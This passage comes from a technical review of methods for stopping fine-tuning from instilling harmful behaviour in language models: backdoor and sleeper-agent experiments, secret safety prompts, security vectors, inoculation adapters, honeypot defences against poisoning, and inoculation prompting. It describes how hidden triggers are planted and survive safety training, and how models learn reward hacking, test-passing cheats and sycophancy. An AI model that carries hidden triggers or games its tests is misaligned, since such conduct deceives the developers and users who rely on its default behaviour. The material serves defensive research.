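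This is encouraging for a developer who can repair the model, but it falls short of redirection's goal, which is to keep harmful behavior out of the default. Users get the model unrepaired, and a model that refuses no harmful requests is unsafe even if ten examples would fix it. Bad behavior can also be recovered, as happened when the pirate models' backdoor returned.

### What a trigger leaves shared

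*Plan B* (Stastny, 2025), a talk about making misaligned models fail less severely, describes a sleeper-agent experiment that deliberately changed the default behavior. Stastny trained GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" when a trigger was present, then fine-tuned it without the trigger to answer ordinary requests in lowercase. The lowercase training either destroyed the backdoor or changed it, though many of the people Stastny asked beforehand had expected no effect on the triggered reply. One version, trained with written-out reasoning, still meowed whenever the trigger appeared. About half of those meows were in lowercase, although its training included no lowercase meows.

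The follow-up used a more dangerous backdoor. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights learned to give useful answers to harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Stastny then trained the models on pairs of responses, again without the trigger. The pairs taught them to prefer

- a refusal to a useful harmful answer
- a refusal to a useless answer
- a useless answer to a useful harmful one.

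A fourth set of pairs taught them to keep helping with harmless requests.

Before this training, another language model rated the triggered answers at around 7.5 out of 10 for how much they would help someone do harm. Training on refusals alone barely changed them. Training on the full set of preferences made most of them much less useful, but some highly harmful ones remained. It also made the models somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests without the trigger, though those answers were almost never useful. *Training with Honeypots* applies a related idea to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It uses decoy answers that look harmful but have no practical value, and reports that failures become rarer and less harmful.

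Stastny's explanation is that the backdoor training had made refusal depend on the trigger but had not given the model a preference about how useful its harmful answers were. This fits the toy setting. The model already refused without the trigger, so more refusal training had little to correct. The backdoor training had not made usefulness or capitalization depend on the trigger, so further training could change them in triggered and untriggered answers at once.

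If this is right, an auxiliary task separates only the features that differ between its cued and uncued examples. A developer might train a model to give malicious financial advice on cue, then fine-tune it with the cue present on harmful data that is also rude. The model could end up malicious only on cue but rude even without it, because the auxiliary task never taught it to be rude only on cue.

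There is some direct evidence that triggered and ordinary behavior share parts of the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined backdoors that switch a model's output language. The researchers swapped activations between prompts with a real trigger and prompts with a fake one to find which attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carried the effect. These heads overlapped strongly with the ones that encode the language of ordinary text. A trigger that reuses existing parts of the network is probably easier to learn, but training on it may also change how those parts work when the trigger is absent.

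Installing a backdoor can also directly change the model's default behavior. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data, using prompts without the trigger. Accuracy barely differed on three common benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. An auxiliary task could have a similar side effect before the model is trained on any harmful data.

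### Safety behind a secret prompt

A provider can also put the good behavior behind the cue. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, designed this defense for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. It appears as BESA in the SafeGrad comparison. The provider takes a few harmful requests with safe answers and puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens in front of each. It mixes these examples into the customer's data, which it leaves unchanged, and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. Once the model is in use, the provider silently adds the secret prompt to every conversation.

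Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples. The attack success rate is the share of harmful questions that the model answered without using a refusal phrase.

| Training | Secret prompt at use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | no | 3.27% |
| Harmful data only | no | 94.91% |
| With 11 plain safety examples | no | 34.91% |
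| With 11 plain safety examples | yes | 33.09% |
| With 11 safety examples behind the secret prompt | no | 26.18% |
| With 11 safety examples behind the secret prompt | yes | 3.64% |

With the secret prompt, a string of random tokens, the model was almost as safe as the original. The same tokens did not protect a model that had not trained with them, so the protection came from the training. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method reduced the attack success rate from 75.64% to 14.91%, while plain safety examples only reduced it to 60%. When Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, the method reduced the rate on Llama from 72% to 10.55%.

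But BESA makes safety the conditional behavior, which leaves the default unprotected. Without the secret prompt, the fine-tuned Llama answered harmful questions eight times as often as the original model. A company that forgets the prompt at use therefore gets the bad behavior, whereas with redirection it would get the good behavior, because there the cue triggers the harmful behavior. Anyone who obtains the weights can also leave the prompt out. The prompt has to stay secret too, because a customer who knew it could attach it to harmful training examples and try to break its association with safe answers.

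The 26.18% also measures leakage. The safety examples always carried the secret prompt, yet they cut the attack success rate by more than two thirds when the prompt was absent, at least as much as the plain examples did. Saxena's experiments with tagged medical advice suggest that harmful behavior often doesn't leak this easily, since at most 1% of answers were misaligned without the tag instruction. If it did, redirection would fail. One possible reason for the difference is that refusing was the model's original default, which Zheng and colleagues showed can be restored with very few examples.

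### What governs the leakage

Similarity between the two contexts has the clearest effect. Palit and colleagues derive it in a small model of memory, where each fact has a question vector made of a part shared by all the facts and a part of its own. The shared part accounts for a fraction α of the vector's squared length. When the model takes a step of size η on a set of new facts, the internal representation of every old fact moves by approximately

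Δh ≈ −η α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the new facts' gradients with respect to their own representations. So the shift is large if old and new questions have much in common, and if the new examples all push in the same direction. If they push in different directions, δ̄ is close to zero and mainly the slower changes specific to each fact remain. We can apply the same reasoning to a cue, although the paper studied only factual recall. Harmful examples of one kind probably push in similar directions, so a good cue would have to make α small by giving cued and ordinary prompts very different representations.

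Even a prompt template can make the contexts different enough. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on grade-school math problems. The data is harmless, but training on it still damages safety somewhat. They trained and tested the model with and without a standard safety prompt. The table gives the percentage of 400 harmful requests that got a maximally harmful answer.

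| | Tested without safety prompt | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| Trained without safety prompt | 11.00 | 1.08 |
| Trained with safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.08 |

The harm was greatest when the training and test prompts matched. A model trained with the safety prompt was safer when tested without it. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend PTST, the method from the SafeGrad comparison that adds a safety prompt only when the model is used. Math skill carried over much better than harm did. The model solved 33.4% of problems when trained and tested without the safety prompt, and 30.0% when the prompt was added only at test time. Changing the context can therefore limit a side effect while preserving most of a useful skill.

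The contexts also have to differ inside the network, and wording the prompts differently doesn't guarantee this. Bouger and colleagues trained their models to ignore one trigger at a time and checked whether the other seven still worked. In Llama 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also removed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly intact. They then compared how much each removal changed every component of the network. The closer these changes were to those needed to remove the French backdoor itself, the less often the French trigger still worked. Across all eight backdoors in this model, the average rank correlation for this relationship was 0.93. All the triggers consisted of three rare words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore that format.

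The learning rate matters more than the first-order rule predicts. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in the replication in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, the rule predicts about three times as many steps, but removal took more than ten times as many. The higher rates also reduced the models' scores on general tests. Palit and colleagues also found that higher learning rates deepened the temporary collapse of old facts, which their small-step theory does not predict. An experiment at a low learning rate can therefore make two behaviors look more separate than they would be at a higher one, which an attacker who controls the training can choose.

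Stastny concluded that training a model on text it would be very unlikely to produce changes its behavior far outside the training examples. He compared the Plan B preferences with a control in which the model learned to refuse some harmful requests in German. Training on the same canned German sentence for every refusal destroyed much of the backdoor, while training on more natural refusals written by Claude had a smaller effect. Stastny suspects that the lowercase training destroyed backdoors for the same reason.

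Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this effect by training a model on one text at a time, using 1,320 short texts. After learning from one text that joy is associated with the color vermilion, a model began to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. The best predictor of this spreading was the probability the model gave the key word in its original context before training. Words with a probability below about one in a thousand spread to unrelated sentences, while more likely words hardly spread. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Two methods, one of which discards the largest weight updates, together reduced the spreading by 50–95% while the models still learned the texts.

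Sun and colleagues measured the probability in context, which matters for an auxiliary task. A safe model gives harmful answers a low probability on an ordinary prompt, so the effects of training on them there should spread widely. A model that has already learned to misbehave on cue would give the same answers a high probability when the cue is present. If the relationship holds for harmful behavior as it does for colors, the effects of fine-tuning with the cue present should then spread much less to the default, as in case (c) of the toy.

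## Security vectors and inoculation adapters

A text trigger uses most of the same weights as the model's default behavior, and similar text can sometimes set off the triggered behavior. A developer may be able to avoid this by using a removable module, usually a LoRA adapter, as the cue. The developer first trains the module to produce the harmful behavior, then freezes its weights and attaches it while fine-tuning the model on risky data, and finally detaches it. This is case (c) of the two-weight model, except that v is frozen.

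If the model is still harmless after fine-tuning, the module may have accounted for the harmful part of the data and left the model to learn the rest, or it may have made the model learn less from all of the data. A learning rate of zero would also keep the model harmless, so an experiment has to show that the model still learned what the developer wanted.

### Security vectors

*Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach in a preprint and called the module a security vector. The published version (2024) adds a term to protect harmless learning. The experiments used 2023 models with about 7 billion weights, so the results are dated, but newer methods rely on the same argument.

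As in case (c), the argument is that a model learns little from an example it already fits. A language model's loss on each training token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit, the score the network turns into p, is p − 1, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to errors like this one.

Suppose the training data answers a harmful request with "Sure", and a safe model gives that word a probability of 0.01. The derivative is −0.99, which pushes the weights hard toward "Sure". If an attached module has already raised the probability to 0.99, the derivative is −0.01 and the push is about a hundred times weaker.

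The 2024 version of the method works as follows:

1. Freeze the model and train the vector, a LoRA adapter, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers.
2. For the last fifth of this training, update the model's own weights on the harmful data too, with three steps on the vector for each step on the model. This imitates the later fine-tuning, so that the vector still fits the harmful answers once the model has changed.
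3. During steps 1 and 2, also apply a KL penalty whenever the vector changes the model's predictions on 200 harmless examples.
4. Attach the frozen vector to the safe model, fine-tune the model's own weights on the new data, and detach the vector.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The harmful rate is the share of 100 harmful requests for which a GPT-3.5 judge gave the model's answer the worst score. MT-Bench measures how well a model holds a conversation. The original model had a harmful rate of 0% and scored 6.94 on MT-Bench.

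| Fine-tuning data | Harmful rate, no vector | Harmful rate, with vector | MT-Bench, no vector | MT-Bench, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 identity-shift examples | 84% | 0% | 4.97 | 6.34 |
| 100 harmful examples | 73% | 0% | 6.38 | 6.67 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 72% | 0% | 6.21 | 6.76 |
| 100 invented profiles | 6% | 0% | 3.80 | 6.01 |
| Profiles and 100 harmful examples | 62% | 0% | 5.17 | 6.59 |
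| Profiles and 1,000 harmful examples | 72% | 0% | 5.66 | 6.69 |

The profiles describe made-up people, and the model had to reproduce them exactly. With the vector attached during training, it always reproduced every profile correctly. The vector therefore doesn't completely block harmless learning, but it could still slow it, since a model that learned more slowly could also have reached 100% by the end.

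The row for profiles alone suggests that the vector reduced learning more generally. The profiles contain nothing harmful, yet fine-tuning on them cut the MT-Bench score to 3.80 without the vector and only to 6.01 with it. The smaller drop was welcome, but it means that some of the protection in the table may not be specific to harm.

Zhou and colleagues ran a better test on the base version of Llama 2 7B, which scored only 2.24 on MT-Bench and had to learn to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on LIMA, a set of instructions with good answers, mixed with 100 harmful examples. The harm score below is the judge's average rating, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

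| Training | Harm score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA only, no vector | 1.98 | 5.51 |
| Mixed data, no vector | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| Mixed data, full method | 1.97 | 5.69 |
| Mixed data, vector trained without step 2 | 2.66 | 5.20 |
| Mixed data, vector trained without the KL penalty | 1.04 | 4.20 |

With the full method, the model behaved almost as if it had never been trained on the harmful examples. Without the KL penalty, it had the best harm scores but learned much less about holding a conversation, which those scores don't measure.

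The vector also has to be trained on the right behavior. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful data with a vector trained on false answers to factual questions, the vector reduced harm only slightly. With the right vector, the model trained on identity-shift examples learned its new name, "Absolutely Obedient Agent", but in a published example it still refused to explain how to shoplift.

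Because the vector is frozen, the model learns any harmful behavior the vector doesn't account for. In the two-weight model, if v is fixed at 0.8, w has to supply the missing 0.2. If v could also change, the two would share the gap and w would end at 0.1. But a trainable vector could also absorb harmless lessons, which the model would lose when the developer detached the vector. The section on gradient routing returns to this choice with GRAFT, whose evaluation includes a comparison with a fixed adapter.

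Zhou and colleagues tested how a poor match between the vector's training data and the fine-tuning data affects the harmful rate. They trained a vector on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests whose answers nearly all start with "Sure, here is", and attached it while fine-tuning on the more varied harmful examples. The harmful rate was 29%, compared with 0% for the usual vector, which was trained on varied examples. When the fine-tuning data came from AdvBench instead, the usual vector cut the rate from 95% to 1%.

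The small-gradient argument does not fully explain these results. The fine-tuning used Adafactor, an optimizer that divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size, so the steps stay about the same size even if all the gradients become a hundred times smaller. In mixed data, the harmless examples keep the estimate large, so the harmful ones have little effect. But the vector also worked when every example was harmful. Perhaps the remaining errors differed from batch to batch and mostly canceled out.

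### Inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested a simpler version of this idea on newer models with up to 70 billion weights. It has three stages:

1. Train a LoRA adapter, called the inoculation adapter, on data that shows only the unwanted trait. Most setups used about 5,000 examples.
2. Attach this adapter with its weights frozen and train a new task adapter on data that shows both a wanted and an unwanted trait.
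3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter.

There is no KL penalty and no rehearsal of the later fine-tuning, and the model's original weights never change.

These experiments also make it easier to distinguish selective protection from reduced learning than the security vector experiments did. Those mixed harmful examples with separate harmless ones, so a method could succeed by making the model ignore the harmful ones. Here, the wanted and unwanted traits appear in the same answers. In one setup, the answers are dangerous advice about extreme sports written in French, and the developer wants the model to learn the French but not the emergent misalignment. A model that ignored these answers would not learn to reply in French either.

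| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | stating how confident it is | poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | citing academic sources | emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | technical terms | emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | all capitals |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | advertising products | emergent misalignment from sports advice |
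| Llama 3.1 70B | French | writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | all capitals | hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | all capitals | sycophancy |

Riché and colleagues measured both the wanted and the unwanted trait on prompts unrelated to the task data. They argue that if the wanted trait were narrow, a method that stops all learning from spreading would look better than it is.

The adapter was compared with inoculation prompting and three other methods. Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) finds activation directions that represent the trait and removes them during training. The third method penalizes the model for drifting from its original predictions on neutral data.

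On average across the nine setups, the inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, but the model also showed less of the wanted trait than after prompting or steering. CAFT and the drift penalty gave worse trade-offs, even though the drift penalty was set to the best of three strengths in each setup.

The confidence intervals are wide because the results varied so much between setups, and Riché and colleagues say they cannot tell how large the advantage over the best alternatives is. Where emergent misalignment is the unwanted trait, the intervals for single setups are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if 480 answers to 48 questions were independent.

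The comparison is also biased in both directions. In the four setups with emergent misalignment, the researchers used the best of three versions each for prompting and steering, and the first inoculation adapter they tried. But they chose the last three setups in the table because prompts did not work well there.

In those three setups, a prompt could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait before training. According to the formula for inoculation prompting, such a prompt should give little protection, and prompting was among the weakest methods. Steering worked in two of the three setups. The inoculation adapter worked in all three, although it suppressed sycophancy in the Gemma model only partly. Gemma had not learned to follow instructions, so the researchers first trained a temporary adapter for instruction-following to keep the inoculation adapter from learning it along with sycophancy.

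The cipher setup gives the clearest evidence against a general slowdown in learning. The task data contained 50,000 French answers encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word, so Llama never saw an ordinary French word in this data. With the inoculation adapter attached during training, Llama learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher. It must have learned something from the encoded answers, although it already knew French and only had to learn to use it.

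### What the adapter has to contain

To test whether the adapter's unwanted trait matters, Riché and colleagues replaced the adapter with one made of random weights of the same overall size. In every setup, the results were about the same as with no defense, so the protection does not come from disturbing the network during training.

Riché and colleagues also tried adapters trained on the wrong trait, such as an all-capitals adapter in the financial advice setup. These suppressed the unwanted trait less than the right adapter did, but on average they still reduced both traits compared with undefended training. Slower learning overall would produce the same pattern. Riché and colleagues suggest instead that the model learned to show both traits partly on the condition that the adapter is present, as Riché and Warncke found for arbitrary prompts. Under either explanation, some of the ordinary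 adapter's effect may not be specific to the trait it carries, which could be why it also reduces the wanted trait somewhat.

The adapter's training data does not have to resemble the task data. In the sports advice setup with French answers, the researchers took ordinary chat prompts and had a language model rewrite the answers to be badly misaligned. They repeated six of the nine setups with adapters trained on the task data's own prompts, with answers rewritten to show only the unwanted trait. To compare the two kinds of adapter, they computed

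(U_undefended − U_method) / (U_undefended − U_original)

where U is how strongly the unwanted trait appears. This is 1 if the model ends up no worse than it started and 0 if the method does nothing. The two kinds of adapter did not differ significantly. A developer could therefore prepare one adapter and reuse it for many fine-tuning jobs, without knowing in advance what the flawed data will look like.

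However, the chat prompts were very diverse, and the paper did not test narrower data. The AdvBench result for security vectors suggests that an adapter trained on only one style of harmful answer would give less protection.

### Gates

To recover more of the wanted trait, Riché and colleagues let the training turn the inoculation adapter down where it doesn't help. A LoRA adapter multiplies the input x at a layer by a matrix A, which compresses it to a few numbers (32 here), and then by a matrix B, which expands them again. The gated inoculation adapter (GIA) puts a gate between the two:

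contribution = B(g ⊙ Ax), with g = σ(Wx + b)

σ gives values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the lists element by element. W and b are trainable, while A and B stay frozen. Every gate starts half open and has a learning rate 30 times that of the task adapter, so it can adjust before the task adapter has learned much.

The complementary version (CGIA) uses the same kind of gate and multiplies the task adapter's compressed numbers by 1 − g, so the task adapter is weak where the inoculation adapter is strong. The developer removes the gates along with the inoculation adapter.

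On average, GIA retained about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. CGIA retained about as much of the wanted trait as undefended training, and its suppression of the unwanted trait was close to that of steering. In three of the nine setups, CGIA's answers were less coherent than those of a model trained on clean data.

Removing CGIA's gates after training also makes the task adapter stronger. If a gate was half open, for example, the adapter goes from half strength to full strength. This amplifies everything the adapter has learned, which might partly explain both CGIA's better retention and its weaker suppression.

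### Hidden triggers and direct requests

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can leave hidden triggers for the unwanted trait. An inoculation adapter should reduce this risk, because it is removed before the model is used and no text can reattach it.

Riché and colleagues looked for such triggers in the three middle setups of the table, using system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. Some negated the inoculation prompt ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), and others copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the topic of the task data. After inoculation prompting, all four kinds brought back unwanted traits. After training with the plain inoculation adapter, the researchers found no new triggers in these setups. They found a few weak ones after GIA in the all-capitals setup, and clear ones after CGIA in both Qwen2.5 setups,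 though these were much weaker than after inoculation prompting.

The gates may cause these triggers. Because the gates depend on the input, they can turn the inoculation adapter down for some prompts and leave the task adapter to learn the unwanted trait on those prompts. Similar prompts could then bring the trait out later.

Riché and colleagues looked for triggers they hadn't thought of by using Petri, a tool in which one language model talks to another and tries to make it misbehave. They audited models from the two sports advice setups, collected the prompts that drew the most harmful behavior from any model, and tested them all on every model. The prompts did not make the models trained with the plain adapter or GIA significantly more misaligned than the original models, which they call weak evidence that triggers are absent or much reduced. The audit did not include CGIA, which had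 shown the most triggers of the three adapter methods.

After training with any of the adapter methods or with inoculation prompting, directly asking for the unwanted trait could often bring it out, and the effect was larger than after training on clean data. Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning in general weakens the model's tendency to refuse. This would explain why the effect also appears after training on clean data, but not why it is smaller there. The flawed data seems to have still affected the model, even though its default behavior looked safe. Anyone deploying such a model should therefore test it on harmful requests as well as innocent questions.

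### Branches that catch poisoned data

Security vectors and inoculation adapters require the developer to know which behavior to prepare for. Honeypot defenses instead add a small branch to the network and rely on it to learn the harmful pattern first. Researchers developed honeypot defenses against data poisoning, where an attacker adds a trigger to a few training examples and gives them all the same wrong label.

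In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used BERT-family text classifiers, which are much smaller than current language models. They found that the lower layers contain enough information to recognize a trigger but not enough to judge, say, whether a film review is positive. They therefore attached a small classifier to the first layer. Its loss gives extra weight to examples it already gets right, so it quickly specializes in the poisoned ones.

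The main network starts training after a warm-up period for the honeypot. For each example, the program divides the honeypot's loss by the main network's recent average loss. If the ratio is below 0.1, the example is suspiciously easy for the honeypot, and the program skips it when training the main network.

An attack that inserted a meaningless word into film reviews succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended RoBERTa model and 6.6% of the time against a defended one. The defense lowered the success rate of another attack, which rewrote reviews in a biblical style, from 100% to 20.9%. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by about one percentage point in both cases.

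The honeypot has to learn the trigger before the main network does. In the experiments with the inserted word, the attack succeeded every time after 200 warm-up steps, but only 8.6% of the time after 400. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 made the main network skip so many clean reviews that its accuracy fell to 67%, where chance is 50%. This defense filters data rather than redirecting learning, because the main network gets no gradient from the examples it skips.

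Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to redirection in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They trained image classifiers from scratch with a shallow shortcut alongside the main network, combining the predictions of both. In the first few epochs, the shortcut learned the triggers faster than the main network did, while the main network was better at recognizing clean images. After training, the developer removes the shortcut.

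The shortcut gave no lasting protection on its own. When Zhu and colleagues used only the ordinary training loss, the average success rate of five attacks against the main network was 90.8%. They say the deep branch eventually memorizes the triggers too.

One reason may be how the predictions are combined. If the shortcut assigns the attacker's label a probability of 1, the main network assigns it 0, and the two are weighted equally, the combined probability is only 0.5. The loss is then −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and training can still reduce it by teaching the main network the trigger. An adapter instead adds to the network's internal activations, so it can bring the loss close to zero by itself.

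Zhu and colleagues therefore added four losses that push the branches' features and predictions apart and keep the shortcut on its existing course. With all four, the average attack success rate fell to 0.5%. When they removed any one loss, at least one attack succeeded.

They also tried different weights for the two branches on an attack that adds a fixed patch to images:

| Weight of main network | Weight of shortcut | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
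|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 82.2% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 85.1% | 47.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| set for each image | set for each image | 89.8% | 0% |

When the shortcut and the main network had equal weights, the shortcut kept some of what it had learned about clean images, and the classifier lost this when the researchers removed the shortcut. When the main network had most of the weight, the classifier kept more accuracy but also learned the attack. Setting the weights for each image according to how uncertain each branch was mostly avoided this trade-off.

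The trigger can still affect the main network when the attack's success rate is 0%. For one poisoned image reported by Zhu and colleagues, the shortcut chose the attacker's label with near certainty, and the main network was just as certain of another wrong label. The extra losses had pushed the main network away from the attacker's label without leading it to the correct one. The same could happen to a language model trained to differ from a malicious branch, since advice can differ from malicious advice and still be unhelpful.

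Zhu and colleagues expect attacks with more complex meaning to be harder for a shortcut to detect. Harmful advice is probably one of these, since a shallow branch can detect a white square in the corner of an image but could not easily distinguish bad medical advice from good.

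## Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses a sentence as the cue, so the developer doesn't have to train an inoculation adapter first. The developer writes an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, adds it to every training example, and fine-tunes as usual, without changing the answers in the data. The developer leaves the instruction out once the model is in use.

Inoculation prompting needs no auxiliary task because a model that follows instructions already has many conditional behaviors. For example, it writes in Spanish when prompted to. In the two-weight model, v is already close to 1 for any behavior that the instruction reliably produces, so the developer starts in case (c). The cue has to be present throughout the harmful training, so only the person who runs the training can use the method.

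Two groups published inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues wrote one, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues wrote the other, which contains the formula for k from the first section.

### Spanish in capital letters

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to grade-school math problems in Spanish, in all capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from this data and carried them over to unrelated chat prompts. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, the model almost never replied in Spanish, but it still often wrote in capitals, even though none of the training answers were in capitalized English. When they trained it with an instruction to capitalize instead, the model learned to write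 Spanish with normal capitalization.

We can explain this by giving each trait its own copy of the two-weight model. The instruction already produces Spanish, so training has little error to correct and the default weight for Spanish hardly changes. The instruction does not produce capitals, so training has to raise the weights for capitals. Because the cue is present during this training too, capitals fall under case (b), where part of the new habit becomes attached to the cue. Capitals, the wanted trait, should therefore be weaker than after ordinary training.

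GPT-4.1 learned to capitalize less well when trained with the instruction to reply in Spanish than without it. Results for Qwen2.5 7B were mixed. After training with the instruction to capitalize, all its replies to a standard "helpful assistant" prompt were in Spanish without capitals. After training with the Spanish instruction, only 35% of its replies to that prompt were in capitalized English, though this rose to 75% when the prompt also told the model to be concise.

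### Teaching the model a new cue

Sometimes no plain instruction brings out the unwanted behavior. Tan and colleagues tested whether a cue could instead get its meaning from an earlier round of training, which an auxiliary task would provide. They first trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer in German under the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers only, using one of three prompts, and checked which language it used under the Bob prompt.

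| Alice and Bob training first | Prompt during the German training | Bob's language afterward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | "You are a helpful assistant." | German |
| yes | "You always speak German." | Spanish |
| yes | "You are Alice." | Spanish |
| no | "You are Alice." | German |

The German training overwrote Bob's Spanish when the prompt was neutral but not when it named Alice, because the model had already learned that Alice speaks German. The last row shows that naming Alice had no effect without the earlier training, although in that run Bob had never learned Spanish.

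This is some of the most direct evidence that an auxiliary task can change where later training takes effect. But it concerns languages the model already spoke, and a taught cue is not always reliable. In a second experiment, Alice wrote in capitals and Bob in Spanish, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on Spanish text in capitals. Bob's name protected against Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did, but Alice's name protected only weakly against capitals. Under a neutral prompt, the average log-probability of an ordinary Spanish answer leveled off at about −5, a probability below 1%.

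### Emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", nearly eliminated misaligned answers to unrelated questions in all three cases. It also greatly reduced them in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 32B.

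Surprisingly, an instruction about malice helps even when the answers are about recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats these answers too as a sign of bad character, and that the instruction provides another explanation for them. The next section compares this kind of explanation with measured gradients.

The inoculated models still learned the narrow behavior and, without any instruction, wrote insecure code at high rates on problems like those in the training data. This is useful if the developer wants to teach the narrow behavior, but the instruction has failed if the developer wants to prevent insecure code.

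The wording of the instruction also matters. Saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error gave good protection, while a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention an error gave none. "You are evil" was much less effective than versions containing the word "malicious".

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tests the method on three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Two were pretrained on data curated to encourage good behavior, and the third was pretrained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning without inoculation produced emergent misalignment rates of 6.6–7.3% across the three, so the curated data made little difference. With a strong inoculation prompt, the rates fell to 0.2–0.3%.

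The paper concludes that the two techniques do not interfere, because the effect of inoculation differed by no more than 3 percentage points across the models. A 3-point margin is loose for an effect of about 7 points, but with the strong prompt all three rates ended so close to zero that any difference must be small.

Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If training had only made the misalignment conditional on the prompt, as in case (c), all of it should have returned. So the models may also have learned less misalignment overall.

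### Hidden triggers and hidden preferences

Inoculation can also protect against a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger string in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Ordinary training produced a model that was misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then added an instruction to all 12,000 examples saying that the assistant was malicious only when the user's message contained "an unusual token". After this training, the trigger had little effect under normal prompts. Instructions that described malice but no trigger were much less effective. The developer therefore didn't need to find the poisoned examples, but did need to suspect that there was a trigger.

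The third test used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favorite animal about 10% of the time before fine-tuning on the numbers and 25% of the time afterward. Instructions that mentioned owls prevented the increase, but an instruction to love birds did not.

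An instruction to *hate* owls worked as well. Tan and colleagues suspect that the numbers had merely made the word "owl" more prominent, since this instruction can't have worked by producing a love of owls. They describe these results as preliminary. Even if they hold up, a developer looking at lists of numbers would have no reason to write an instruction about owls.

### Which prompts protect

Wichers and colleagues studied how to choose the instruction. They fine-tuned small open models on data that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit, and tried several instructions for each habit. They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the habit before training. The last column gives the correlation between the strength of this effect and how well the instruction protected the model.

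| Model | Skill | Bad habit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | solving coding problems | writing code that only passes the visible test | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | rating restaurant reviews | giving higher ratings if a review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | finding greatest common divisors | agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B base | writing persuasive replies on Reddit | toxicity | 0.69 |

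The correlations fit the two-weight model, where a larger starting value of v leaves less for w to learn. But they include neutral and irrelevant instructions, so part of each correlation may only show that an instruction has to be about the right habit. The correlations are a weaker guide to choosing among relevant instructions. Three instructions made Gemma strongly sycophantic before training but protected it poorly. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective.

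Wichers and colleagues also ran the coding test on Qwen 2 7B base. Before training, the model did not cheat under any of the instructions, which they think is because it had not learned to follow instructions. They acknowledge in a summary that some of the instructions protected it anyway. Even when every training solution was a cheat, the model solved more problems after training with two of the four instructions than it had before. It had probably used the same examples to learn Python syntax and how to follow a request.

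Safety training can cause the opposite problem, because a model that refuses to be malicious may ignore an instruction to be malicious, and the instruction then does little to explain the harmful data. Riché and colleagues found that their instructions often failed to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment in the original models. They had to write ten variants to find a stronger one, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

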